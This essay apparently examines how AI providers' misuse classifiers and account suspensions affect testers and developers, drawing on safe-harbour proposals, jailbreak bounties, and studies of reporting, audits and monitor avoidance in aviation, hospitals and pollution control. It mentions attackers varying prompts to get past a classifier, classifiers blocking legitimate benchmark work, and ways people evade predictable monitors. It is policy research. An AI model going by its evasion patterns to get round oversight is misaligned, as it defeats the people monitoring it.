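LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, found that on most of its benchmarks Fable 5.1 was usually partway through the analysis when it was blocked, typically after running four commands. In 40% of these cases, it had opened a data file in a format used for measurements of individual cells. The data may have triggered the block, in which case the tester couldn't have avoided it by wording her question more carefully.

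A block can also stop outsiders from checking a provider's claims. Anthropic published scores of 84% to 93% for Mythos 5 on the ProgramBench test. The public can't use Mythos 5, and Fable 5's classifiers block the ProgramBench tasks. At launch, Fable 5 also had hidden limits on AI-development work. Anthropic later replaced those limits with an ordinary fallback.

All this left outsiders knowing less about Fable, but it didn't make the testers more secretive. Vals AI published its scores both ways, along with the number of tasks that needed help. The ARC Prize Foundation did withhold its private tests, but because it objected to data retention, not false alarms.

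### Fear of losing an account

A tester whose request is blocked loses one result, but an account suspension can end all her other research on that provider's models. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues that the risk of suspension deters people from testing at all. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) The paper reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney have suspended accounts over public-interest research, but withholds most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity.

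The paper does describe one case. Reid Southen, an artist and one of the paper's authors, found that the image generator Midjourney had what he called a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended him without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars. It also banned credit cards and email addresses, which made it difficult to open a new account.

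The evidence that researchers are deterred comes from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues. By their account, many researchers start only after someone else has gone first, and copy what that person did. Some may test milder attacks than the ones that matter most, or share their findings only with close contacts. Many were also nervous about testing OpenAI's models, although OpenAI was often lax in enforcing its rules. These researchers may therefore have overestimated *s*, the chance of a mistaken suspension.

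I find this believable, but the size of the effect is hard to estimate. The paper doesn't count abandoned projects, and much of it concerns what researchers "might" do. It acknowledges that its authors mostly heard from people who had chosen to do safety research, so they could have missed the people the rules deterred most. On the other hand, they were campaigning for a policy change. A summary by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) says companies "often" block safety research through restrictive terms or suspensions. The paper documents the restrictive terms well, but it doesn't show that suspensions were common.

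The evidence also doesn't show that misuse monitors caused the suspensions. Midjourney had changed its terms to threaten people who did this kind of copyright research with suspension or legal action, so it may have suspended Southen on purpose. A more accurate classifier won't prevent a company from suspending testers because it dislikes what they find.

Testers also keep flaws to themselves for reasons unrelated to monitors. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Many researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Only 3 of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports, and one form has 53 fields. Someone who finds a flaw in several companies' models may have to fill in a different form for each, and may give up before finishing.

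### What a safe harbour would promise

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who test in good faith under stated conditions. The 2024 paper proposes two. Under a legal safe harbour, a provider would agree not to sue testers who follow its disclosure rules, which usually require them to report a flaw promptly and keep the details confidential for about 90 days. Under a technical safe harbour, the provider would make reasonable efforts not to penalise testers' accounts. It would also hear appeals and restore any account it had suspended by mistake.

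The technical safe harbour needs a way to recognise testers. The paper suggests that they register their projects in advance, giving their institution, API key, topics and dates. When a tester's account sets off an alarm, the provider would check for a matching registration before deciding what to do. Alternatively, universities and non-profits could vouch for testers and take responsibility for any misuse.

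One objection is that attackers can also claim to be researchers, and they have passed off real break-ins as defensive work. Anthropic already blocks red teaming on Fable 5 because it has no good way to tell which users are legitimate.

Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection would depend on what people do, not who they say they are. Someone who claims to be a researcher and then steals data has broken the conditions, so the provider can still sue. This seems right for lawsuits, which come after the person has acted. It works less well for blocks, because a provider has to decide whether to hand over an exploit before it knows what the user will do with it.

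A provider could keep blocking the requests but promise not to suspend the account. This would address most of the objection, but suspension can stop an attacker who keeps varying a prompt until one version gets past the classifier. A provider that promised this to everyone who claimed to be testing would lose that defence, so it would still need something like registration.

Registration has its own drawback, because it favours people with institutional backing. One of the paper's criteria is whether the account belongs to someone at a recognised academic or research institution. Southen, the only suspended tester whose case the paper describes, might well have failed to meet it. The paper acknowledges that the trade-offs need more empirical study.

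Providers have adopted parts of the proposal. OpenAI read an early draft and extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety, although the proposal still describes the scope as ambiguous. At the time, Anthropic and Meta protected only security research, and each reserved the right to decide who was acting in good faith. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) invites people to report jailbreaks by email but doesn't cover adversarial testing of its models. In May 2026 the rules of Anthropic's general bug bounty, which pays for reports of security flaws, also excluded jailbreaks. In the bounty's safe harbour, Anthropic promises not to take legal action but doesn't promise to leave a tester's account open.

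In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other companies, announced a standard safe harbour for AI research. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith testing as authorised, not to sue testers, and to support them if someone else sues. The company also grants testers limited exemptions from its terms of service, which might protect some accounts, but HackerOne didn't mention suspensions in the announcement or name any company that had signed up.

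Providers also arrange outside tests. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* describes OpenAI's network of outside red-teamers, whom the company selects and commissions, some for as little as five to ten hours a year. These testers have less to fear from a monitor, but OpenAI decides what they work on.

### Reporting a jailbreak to Anthropic

When Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme where researchers can report ways around its cybersecurity safeguards, and said it was creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. In 2024, Anthropic had offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests, against a safety system it hadn't yet released. The new programme covers a model that anyone can use, and gives testers a legitimate way to tell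 Anthropic what they did.

The programme is only a partial answer to the case for a safe harbour. It covers cybersecurity jailbreaks, so it doesn't help a biologist whose benchmark falls back halfway through. In its announcements, Anthropic doesn't promise testers fewer blocks or protection from suspension. Someone looking for a jailbreak will usually set off the classifier many times before finding anything to report, and until then their account may look just like an attacker's.

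Anthropic has also drafted a scale for rating jailbreak severity from 0 to 4. A technique scores 0 if it gives attackers nothing they couldn't get from existing tools. The Amazon researchers' technique might have scored 0 or close to it, because weaker models could do the same things, yet it led to a classifier that flags more harmless work. Reporting a minor jailbreak could therefore cause more false alarms for everyone, including the tester who reported it. That might make some testers hesitate to report, though Amazon's findings still came out.

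The scale also gives a lower score to a jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. This makes sense for security, because fewer attackers will learn the technique. But it means a tester can tell Anthropic more while the public learns nothing new, at least until she publishes.

### Are testers hiding their tests?

None of these testers describes disguising a test because of a false alarm. Southen comes closest, because Midjourney suspended him repeatedly. He presumably came back with new accounts, and Midjourney may not have known at first who was using them. But he published his findings openly under his own name, with the scientist Gary Marcus, and it isn't clear that a monitor's mistake had anything to do with the suspensions.

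Other researchers preferred Meta's Llama models because they could run them on their own machines without risking suspension. Fear of suspension therefore affected which models people tested, and researchers may learn little about a hosted model with many more users from a flaw in Llama. However, some would have chosen Llama anyway, because many researchers also need to examine a model's internal workings, which providers of hosted models rarely allow.

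A hidden test doesn't prove that the tester feared a false alarm. An honest tester may stay anonymous to get a more accurate result, because a provider that knows which requests are tests could treat them differently. False alarms do give testers another reason to hide. Anthropic's general bug bounty requires participants to add their HackerOne name to their requests, and someone who expects those requests to look like attacks might prefer to leave it off. But no one in these accounts reports hiding tests because of false alarms, so this remains an inference from testers' incentives.

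## What does research on error reporting say about punishment and silence?

Researchers have hardly studied whether AI developers hide work that might get them into trouble, but they have spent decades studying nurses, pilots and construction workers, who often know about a mistake or an injury that nobody else has noticed. Many keep quiet if they expect to suffer for reporting it. Developers may behave differently, because a developer flagged by mistake has done nothing wrong and the provider already has her prompt.

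### The hospital units with the most errors

Amy Edmondson, a Harvard researcher, found that well-led hospital units had more drug errors on record, though she had expected them to make fewer. Her 1996 paper, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, covered eight units in two urban teaching hospitals. Psych Safety summarises it under the same title.

For six months, investigators read patients' charts every day, visited the units and collected confidential written reports. They detected anywhere from 2.3 to 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient-days, depending on the unit. Edmondson also asked nurses, doctors and pharmacists to rate their unit and its nurse manager, and 159 of 289 replied. Units that rated their manager's coaching more highly had higher error rates, with a correlation of 0.74. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings of the units matched exactly.)

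Good managers presumably don't cause drug errors, so Edmondson's explanation was that their staff were more willing to reveal them. Her best evidence compares errors by how the investigators learned of them. The rate of errors they knew about only from voluntary reports had a correlation of 0.79 with coaching, compared with 0.31 for errors that also turned up in the charts. Harmful drug reactions that involved no human mistake showed no relationship with leadership, which makes it less likely that the well-led units simply had patients who were harder to treat. Another researcher, who had seen neither the error rates nor the survey, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes, and the ranking largely matched the error rates. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said her manager made her feel "on trial".

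With only eight units, the true correlation with coaching could be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.95 by the usual approximation, and the gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could easily be due to chance. Edmondson also acknowledged that she couldn't separate the errors people made from the errors investigators detected.

Her warning about error counts holds even if her correlations don't, because

$$\text{errors recorded} = \text{errors made} \times \text{share revealed}.$$

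Suppose an open unit makes 10 errors per 1,000 patient-days and reports 80% of them, while a frightened unit makes 20 and reports 20%. The hospital records 8 errors in the open unit and 4 in the frightened one, so the more dangerous unit looks twice as safe. If a new manager then cuts the frightened unit's errors to 15 and persuades staff to report 60% of them, its recorded errors rise from 4 to 9, and her superiors might conclude that she made things worse.

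A fall in reports is just as ambiguous. The Air Charter Safety Foundation, which runs a reporting programme for charter operators, received 2,079 reports in 2025, and the number was falling from year to year. In its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*, the foundation treats the decline as an encouraging sign that its members' safety measures are working, but promises to keep checking that "Reporting Fatigue" isn't the cause.

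Later research hasn't settled how openness affects reporting. Montgomery, Chalili and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological safety and patient safety*, reviewed nine studies of psychological safety, the belief that people can speak frankly at work, and drew no clear conclusion. Five of the studies found a significant link with some measure of patient safety, but in two of those, teams with more psychological safety reported fewer errors, the opposite of Edmondson's result. In another, doctors in a radiation oncology department expressed the most psychological safety but were less likely than their colleagues to use the reporting system.

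Nurses say that fear keeps them from reporting incidents. *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care*, a review of earlier studies, found that many feared discipline or losing their jobs if they filed a report. Some were also uneasy about who else might read it, which is closer to a wish for confidentiality than a fear of punishment.

People's stated fears are weaker evidence than records of what they did after being punished. Kyriakeli, Tsara and colleagues (2026), in *Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents*, reviewed 44 studies of how hospitals treat staff after an incident. Supportive treatment was generally associated with less distress among staff, but none of the studies followed people over time to see whether it changed how often they reported incidents or spoke up. Such a study would be the most useful comparison for a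 developer's behaviour after a false alarm.

### Aviation without punishment

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) enforces safety rules, so a pilot might hesitate to tell it that she has broken one. The FAA started a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975 and by August had arranged for NASA to receive the reports instead.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current terms. Each report has a strip that identifies the sender. NASA stamps the strip with the time, returns it to the sender and normally keeps no copy. It then removes any other identifying details from the report. The FAA promises not to ask for the reports or use them in enforcement, but NASA passes on reports of crimes and accidents with the names attached. According to NASA, the system's staff are pilots, controllers and mechanics, many of them retired, so they know the work described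 in the reports.

The FAA may still hear about the incident from someone else. The pilot can then produce her strip as proof that she reported it, and will escape a fine or suspension if she meets four conditions:

- She broke the rule inadvertently.
- The incident didn't involve a crime or an accident, or show that she was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA hasn't found her in violation of the rules in the previous five years.
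- She sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it.

The strip works like insurance, and is most useful to a pilot who suspects that somebody else saw what happened. But it only protects her from the penalty. The FAA can still find that she broke the rules, and even if that finding were wrong and she paid no fine, she would lose the protection for the next five years.

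We can't tell from these terms how many pilots would have kept quiet without them. Denmark comes closer to a test, because its rules changed twice within a few years. In 1997 the Danish aviation authority had to release the contents of incident reports under the country's freedom of information law. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to Christensen, then a director at the authority, in *Learning from Incidents* (2007). He mentions no change in the penalties. The change was in who could read the reports, though publicity may also have made pilots more worried about prosecution.

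In August 2001, a new Danish civil aviation law made reporting compulsory and confidential, and barred the authorities from prosecuting people on the basis of what they reported. *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) records an increase of more than 75% in reports of flight incidents, and 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002.

Air traffic controllers changed their reporting even more. They filed 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before, according to GAIN's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide from an international network of airlines, regulators and unions. Reports of aircraft coming closer together than the rules allow rose from 15 to between 40 and 50. More than 900 of the new reports were about other kinds of event, which controllers seem to have hardly reported before.

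Immunity was only one of several changes that could have increased reporting. The law removed the penalty for admitting a mistake, but it also introduced a penalty for hiding one and restored confidentiality. At Naviair, the air traffic control company, managers wrote to every controller, held briefings and set up a new department to investigate incidents and reply to the people who reported them.

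The rise in flight reports may also have been partly a recovery. If the number had stayed at half its 1996 level until the law changed, a 75% increase would have brought it back to only about 88% of that level. Recovery is a less likely explanation for the controllers' figures, since they had filed so few reports before. I think the Danish case is good evidence that changing the rules can bring out a great deal of hidden information, but I don't think it measures the effect of immunity alone.

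After the authority ran a campaign about aircraft wrongly entering runways, recorded cases in private aviation rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to 9 by 2006. Christensen describes the fall as gradual improvement. He is probably right, because the authority still received about 3,700 reports of all kinds a year, so people hadn't simply stopped reporting.

### Where forgiveness stops

Neither country exempts everything from punishment. Denmark's immunity doesn't cover accidents, sabotage or negligence due to drink or drugs, and a person has to report within 72 hours to receive it. The idea behind such limits is called just culture, in which people trust that they can report honest errors safely and know which behaviour will still be punished.

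The psychologist James Reason, who wrote the foreword to the GAIN guide, thought the earlier "no-blame" approach failed to deal with people who knowingly take dangerous risks. He reports that organisations using the newer approach judge only about 10% of actions that contribute to bad events to be culpable. If that is right, people could safely report most of what goes wrong.

They also need to be able to predict whether they will be punished. New Zealand's aviation authority chose to tolerate carelessness and punish recklessness, but the law still made careless mistakes an offence. The authority believed this made many people hesitate to report, because they had to rely on its director to remain lenient. This is a regulator's opinion, but it is plausible that people trust a rule more than an official's good intentions. Edmondson similarly said in Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001)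 that a leader who invites staff to speak but doesn't mean it can silence them more effectively than an open authoritarian.

The line is also hard to apply. In *Classifying Unsafe Health and Care Behaviors in the Context of Just Culture*, people classified unsafe care shown in videos. Their judgements varied most for behaviour between honest error and recklessness, such as skipping a feasible safety step under pressure. A nurse who has skipped such a step can't easily predict how her managers will classify it, so a promise to punish only the reckless may not reassure her.

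### Injuries that nobody records

People also keep quiet about their own injuries. Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti (2008) studied 37 construction companies whose 2,400 workers were building a semiconductor factory. The study compared the injuries in the companies' legally required logs with those reported to the site owner's insurance programme, according to *Construction Workers' Reasons for Not Reporting Work-Related Injuries* (Moore, Cigularov and colleagues, 2013). Companies with a poor safety climate, where workers didn't think safety was taken seriously, left 81% of eligible injuries out of their logs, compared with 47% at companies with a good climate. *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms*, a later survey of semiconductor workers in Korea, reports these percentages from the 2008 study.

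If two companies each have 100 injuries, the one with the poor climate will log 19 and the one with the good climate will log 53. If the first company had 200 injuries, it would log 38 and still appear safer than the second.

Someone had reported these injuries to the insurance programme, but they were missing from the employer's log. This suggests that companies were failing to record injuries as well as workers failing to mention them, although readers often take the finding only as evidence that frightened workers stay silent. An employer might similarly fail to record alarms about its staff's use of AI if it receives them itself and does not want a long list.

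Moore and colleagues surveyed union members, and 36 of the 135 who responded had at some point failed to report an injury. Of those 36, 72% said the injury was small, and 47% accepted pain as part of the job. Fewer feared losing work, with 25% afraid that contractors wouldn't hire them again and 22% afraid that they would lose their current job. Four worried that a report would lead to a new safety rule that made their work harder. Testers have a similar reason not to report a minor jailbreak.

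Only 22% of the workers who received this survey replied, and 36 people are too few to tell us much about a whole industry. A larger survey by Lipscomb and colleagues, of 1,020 apprentice carpenters, gives clearer evidence that punishment discourages reporting. EHS Today, a trade magazine, reports that injury reporting was 50% less prevalent where employers disciplined workers for getting hurt. The apprentices weren't assigned to employers at random, though, and employers who punished injuries may have discouraged reporting in other ways too.

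Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses*, found a similar pattern in a Chinese hospital for infectious diseases. The 872 nurses who answered the survey recalled 747 exposures to patients' blood or other fluids in the past year, for instance through needle injuries. They hadn't reported half of these, although reporting can lead to tests and preventive treatment. Under-reporting was less common among nurses who thought the hospital took safety seriously. After adjustment for other differences, it was 56% more common among those who had little or no idea how to report. A good deal of silence that looks like fear may therefore come from not knowing how to report.

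### Companies that prefer not to know

A company can also avoid having to report a fault by never looking for it. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, argued that firms might check their compliance with environmental law too rarely because they fear regulators will use the results against them.

Suppose a factory has a 20% chance of an undetected leak, for which the fine is $100,000 even if the factory has since repaired it. If the factory never looks, the regulator has a 5% chance of finding a leak. If the factory writes an audit report describing the leak, that chance rises to 30%. The expected fine is then

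$$0.20 \times 0.05 \times \$100{,}000 = \$1{,}000$$

without an audit, and $6,000 with one. The factory has a reason not to look, even before it pays for the audit. These numbers are invented, but they show why a heavier fine may not help. Doubling it would make a leak more costly to the factory, and would also raise the penalty for having looked from $5,000 to $10,000.

Pfaff and Sanchirico propose a lower fine for firms that made a real effort to investigate themselves. A regulator usually can't observe that effort, so their paper considers three signs of it: how the firm discovered the violation, whether it disclosed it, and whether it corrected it.

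The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted a policy of this kind in 1995. If a firm finds a violation through systematic checks, promptly discloses and corrects it, and meets several other conditions, the EPA waives the punitive part of the fine. The agency can still recover any money the firm saved by breaking the rule. In the example, a firm that qualified would face no punitive fine for a leak it found and reported, so an audit would now save it $1,000 in expected fines.

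In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) compared the violations that firms disclosed under the policy with those the EPA found by its usual methods. The disclosed violations were typically less serious, and more often concerned failures to file reports than actual pollution. Firms may have been hiding their worst violations, or firms with serious violations may have been the least likely to audit themselves. Firms careful enough to conduct audits may also have had few serious violations to find.

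In *Coerced Confessions*, Short and Toffel (2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations under the policy if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them, and also if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. The link between enforcement and disclosure is evidence against the view that monitoring simply drives people into hiding. But it may not apply as well to AI developers, who can download an unmonitored model more easily than a factory can move to an unmonitored country.

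### Developers with nothing to confess

Most of these schemes offer forgiveness, but a developer whose legitimate work sets off an alarm wants the provider to accept that she did nothing wrong. The FAA's terms would be nearly useless to a penetration tester, because they cover only inadvertent violations and she asked for the exploit on purpose. Just culture has the same gap, since it separates honest mistakes from recklessness and her request was neither.

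This isn't enough reason to dismiss the older research. The injured carpenters and many of the nurses exposed to blood had no wrongdoing to confess either, and they still kept quiet when they expected reporting to cause trouble. But once they reported an injury, their employers knew they had been hurt. None of these studies compares people punished rightly with people punished wrongly, so they can't show whether a false accusation silences people more than a correct one.

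A bigger difference is that providers of hosted models capture prompts automatically. A nurse can keep her mistake to herself, but a developer has sent the provider her request before she knows whether it will cause an alarm, though she can still withhold other things.

| What a developer could withhold | Does the provider get it automatically? | Closest case in the older research |
|---|---|---|
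| Her prompt | Yes, while she uses the hosted model | None of these cases |
| The real purpose of her work | Only if she writes it down | Staff who leave sensitive details out of incident reports |
| A complaint about a false alarm | No | Nurses who don't report exposure to blood |
| A flaw she finds in a model | It may see the test, but not her conclusion | Pilots and controllers who don't report incidents |
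| A test she decides not to run | No | Firms that don't audit themselves |

People who file a report may still leave things out. *Beyond the report*, a study of maternity services, compared written incident reports with interviews. Staff described conflicts with colleagues as important in the interviews but rarely mentioned them in the reports, partly because they feared blame or damaged relationships. A developer who rewords a prompt to avoid an alarm may similarly leave out important information.

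The halving of pilots' reports in Denmark in 1998 is also relevant to developers, but it supports a different explanation of secrecy. Pilots reported less once outsiders could read their reports, and there was no sign that the authorities had begun making more mistakes about pilots. A company that rejects a model because the provider will store its prompts may be reacting in much the same way.

A nurse who distrusts her manager can't quickly change hospitals, so she stays and says less, but a developer can often move work to another model within hours. Punishment may therefore reduce a provider's traffic more than it reduces developers' reports, and we can learn little from the size of the Danish increases about how much traffic a more lenient provider would regain.

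Edmondson's distinction between the errors that happen and the errors people reveal also applies to complaints about false alarms. A provider that receives 50 complaints in a month might have raised 100 false alarms and heard about half of them, or raised 5,000 and heard about one in a hundred. A new complaints form could increase complaints even if the monitor stayed the same, because more developers would know where to send them.

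## What do studies of audits and inspections show about avoidance?

People can escape scrutiny by keeping quiet or by behaving well only where an inspector looks. Inspectors can't easily detect the second, because the evidence is in places they don't check. The best studies of it use another source of information that the people under inspection don't control, such as a satellite or a student working undercover on an assembly line. These studies show that people sometimes move what they are hiding out of an inspector's sight, but audits in Indonesia and India still achieved much of what they were meant to.

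### Ecuador's missing revenue

In 2011 and 2012, Ecuador's tax authority emailed almost 8,000 notices to firms that had reported less revenue than records from their customers, banks and card companies showed. Each notice asked for a corrected return. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) compared the firms' returns before and after the notices. The tax years were already over, so firms could no longer change what they had earned, only what they reported.

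Most firms did nothing, and only 11% to 19% filed a correction, depending on the round of notices. Some notices never arrived. The authority could prosecute a firm for ignoring a notice only if it had delivered the notice by hand, which was too expensive.

In two of the three rounds, the notice stated how much revenue the authority knew about. In those rounds, firms that raised their reported revenue did so by 93 cents for every dollar of the discrepancy, and more than a third of the firms that filed corrections matched the authority's figure exactly. In the round where the notice omitted that figure, only 6% matched it, and firms raised their reported revenue by 36 cents per dollar. Firms seem to have admitted roughly what they thought the authority could prove.

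They also raised their reported costs by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue. Firms pay tax on profit, so each dollar of discrepancy added less than four cents to the amount that Ecuador could tax:

$$0.93 \times (1 - 0.96) \approx 0.037.$$

Records from other companies covered only some of a firm's costs, so the authority couldn't tell real costs from invented ones without a full audit. Firms changed the "Other Administrative Costs" line most often.

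Carrillo and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that many firms had carelessly left out part of their business and then added both its revenue and its costs when reminded. Of the firms that received notices, 28% had originally reported no revenue at all, which is unlikely to be an oversight. The profit rate on the added business was also unrelated to the rate on the original return. Still, some of the added costs may have been real. Some firms hide real costs along with revenue to look small, and once they have to reveal the revenue, they have good reason to claim those costs too.

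### Clean air every sixth day

American counties can face penalties if their air contains too many particles, and the EPA judges them by readings from monitoring stations. Running a station every day costs about $41,000 a year, compared with $21,000 for every sixth day. The EPA therefore lets hundreds of stations follow the cheaper schedule, and it publishes the monitoring dates a year ahead.

*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare monitored and unmonitored days around the 1,193 sites that measured pollution one day in every six. Particle pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, a gap about as large as the one between weekdays and weekends.

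The evidence that the schedule caused this is strong. Almost nothing in the weather or the economy runs on a six-day cycle. Zou found no gap around stations that measured every day, or around stations that mostly followed the six-day schedule but tracked pollutants with no legal limit. When a station closed, the gap around it disappeared. The gap around stations that measured every third day was less than 0.3%, which could easily be chance.

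The 1.6% gap is small, but it is an average that includes many periods when a county had little reason to cheat. After a month in which a county's particle level had exceeded the annual limit, the gap was over 7%. Local governments seem to have contributed to the gap, since they were 10% more likely on monitored days to issue a public warning asking people to drive less and save energy. But Zou estimates that the schedule influenced only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, so the warnings probably explain only part of the gap.

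Polluters seem to have cut back on monitored days without moving the pollution to other days. When stations closed, pollution rose on the days that had been monitored and hardly changed on the others, which suggests that the air on unmonitored days had been about as dirty as it would have been without monitoring. Monitoring made the air somewhat cleaner on one day in six, but it also meant that the official record understated the pollution people were breathing.

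A government can also stop its monitor from recording. Mu, Rubin and Zou, in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether monitors tended to shut down when local authorities had forecast bad air. One monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on such days, and clusters of monitors in 14 metropolitan areas showed a similar pattern. A company that paused its AI logs before a sensitive task would leave the same kind of gap, so an auditor might learn more from the timing of gaps than from their number.

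### Less theft and more jobs for relatives

An audit can do more good than harm even if people find a way around it. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, ran an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A village normally had a 4% chance of a government audit. Before work began, Olken randomly chose some villages and had their officials told that auditors would definitely come. The auditors would read their findings aloud at a village meeting.

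When the roads were finished, engineers dug samples out of them to estimate how much material the builders had used. Surveyors asked local suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Olken compared the estimates with the officials' accounts and found that 27.7% of road spending was missing in the ordinary villages and 19.2% in the audited ones. Most versions of the analysis show a fall of seven to nine percentage points, but one shows 4.8, so the size of the effect is somewhat uncertain.

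The auditors checked the accounts and the road, but not who had worked on it. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road than in other villages, and relatives of village officials were 8 points more likely. These effects are large, since only 30% of surveyed households had such work.

Olken tentatively suggests that officials were replacing some of the money they could no longer steal with favours for their families. They might instead have hired people they trusted so that the road would pass inspection. If so, they should also have hired more villagers with many social connections, but the audits had no clear effect on that. Relatives were also more likely to get the better-paid skilled jobs. Even if officials were doing their families favours, a village with more nepotism and 30% less missing money is probably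 better off.

Almost a fifth of the money still went missing when officials knew an audit was coming. The auditors found problems in 90% of the villages they visited, but these were mostly bad paperwork, such as missing receipts or a ledger that didn't follow the rules. Bad paperwork looked suspicious but didn't prove theft, so officials who were certain of an audit could still expect to get away with stealing a good deal.

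Audits may also make other people less watchful. In some villages in the same experiment, Olken had hundreds of invitations handed out for the meetings where officials accounted for the money. On average, this had little effect on missing spending. A later analysis, *Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020), found that the villagers' involvement did reduce missing spending, but only where there was no audit. An employer might similarly watch its staff less closely if it knows its AI provider is monitoring them.

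### Workers who hid their best methods

The people who dodged these checks were mostly hiding things that the authorities would have been right to stop. By contrast, Bernstein (2012), in *The Transparency Paradox*, studied workers who hid better ways of doing their jobs at what was then the world's second-largest mobile phone factory, in southern China. Managers could see across floors as long as several football fields, and workers could tell a manager's rank from a distance by the colour of her hat.

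Bernstein placed three Chinese-born students on the assembly lines as ordinary workers. Their colleagues soon taught them a "ton of little tricks" and warned them to stop using them whenever a manager or customer came near. One student estimated that a trick for applying bar-code stickers was at least four times as fast as the official method. Workers acted as lookouts, and the suggestion boxes stayed empty. The whiteboard for one line showed exactly 240 units hour after hour, because any shortfall would bring managers over to complain.

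The factory paid workers a flat rate per shift, so they didn't earn more by working faster. They hid their methods because explaining them was too much trouble, since managers would want data that the workers didn't have. If workers departed from the official method to fix a problem on the line, managers would blame the departure for the problem.

Bernstein had planned to test making the lines more visible, but he tested curtains instead after a worker told one of the students that the workers could get much more done behind one. For five months, two of 16 production lines, chosen at random, worked inside curtains like those around hospital beds, on day and night shifts. Their output of defect-free data cards rose from 216 to 240 an hour, or 11%, while the other lines stayed at about 219.

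The crews probably didn't improve just because they knew that researchers were studying them, which sometimes makes people work harder. The night shift believed the curtain was there for the day shift, and the crews who had started on nights improved at least as much as those who had started on days. Two lines are a small sample, though, and the factory changed its production before Bernstein could remove the curtain and see whether output fell.

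Managers could still walk behind the curtain, and computers still reported each line's output and defects. Inside, workers taught each other their jobs and tried out new methods together, including 16 that the students counted in the first week. After about a month, analysts noticed the higher output, and many people went in to see what was different. Watching the workers less closely gave the factory a better chance to learn from them. But the workers still weren't open with everyone. They moved the whiteboard outside the curtain and kept writing tidy hourly figures on it, while computer screens inside showed the real ones.

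### Auditors who told the truth

In the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors were a large part of the problem. Since 1996, plants likely to pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, whom the plant chose and paid. A plant could often buy a report for less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors presumably weren't taking them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a reform at about half of 473 plants, which they chose at random. The reform had four parts:

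- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, nearly twice what other plants reported paying.
- Independent engineers repeated a fifth of the auditors' readings without warning.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits wrongly reported that a reading met the legal limit, and suspiciously many readings fell just below the limit. The reform made such false reports 80% less likely. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully at the plants in the reform, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

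Average pollution at the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punishes most harshly. Duflo and colleagues measured this in a separate survey about six months after the last audits, so it can't simply be a change in what auditors wrote down. Plants didn't respond by refusing to submit reports either. In the reform group, 70% submitted one in each year, compared with 74% of the other plants in the first year and 64% in the second. Neither difference was statistically significant.

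A textile plant can't easily hide its dyeing from the regulator, and one that doesn't submit an audit risks closure and the loss of its water and electricity. This probably helps explain why better monitoring led to less pollution rather than more hiding.

The experiment can't show which part of the reform mattered most, because every plant in the group got the whole package. Assigning the auditor may not be enough. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* studies Chinese cities that don't choose the firms running their air-monitoring stations, and finds a clear drop in air pollution around the time a city signs a related contract with its assigned firm. If the drop came from more flattering readings, the cities had found a new way to influence firms they couldn't choose.

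Gujarat's auditors were too lenient because the plants paid them. Developers also pay the AI providers that monitor them, but a provider is blamed if its model helps an attacker, while honest developers bear much of the harm from a false alarm. This gives the provider a reason to be too strict, although it loses customers if it raises too many false alarms. Encouragingly, the Gujarat experiment suggests that inspectors become more accurate when they are rewarded for accuracy. Anthropic's arrangement for letting large customers investigate alarms about their own staff risks too much leniency, because it puts those customers in much the same position as a plant that chose its own auditor.

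### When people avoid a monitor

Avoidance was easier in these studies when people had a convenient alternative that nobody monitored, when they could predict the monitoring, and when they gained from better measured results whether or not their behaviour had improved.

| Study | Unwatched alternative | What people could predict | What depended on the measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecuador | Reporting higher costs | The revenue that the authority knew about | The tax bill |
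| United States | Polluting on the other five days | The monitoring dates | Penalties for the county |
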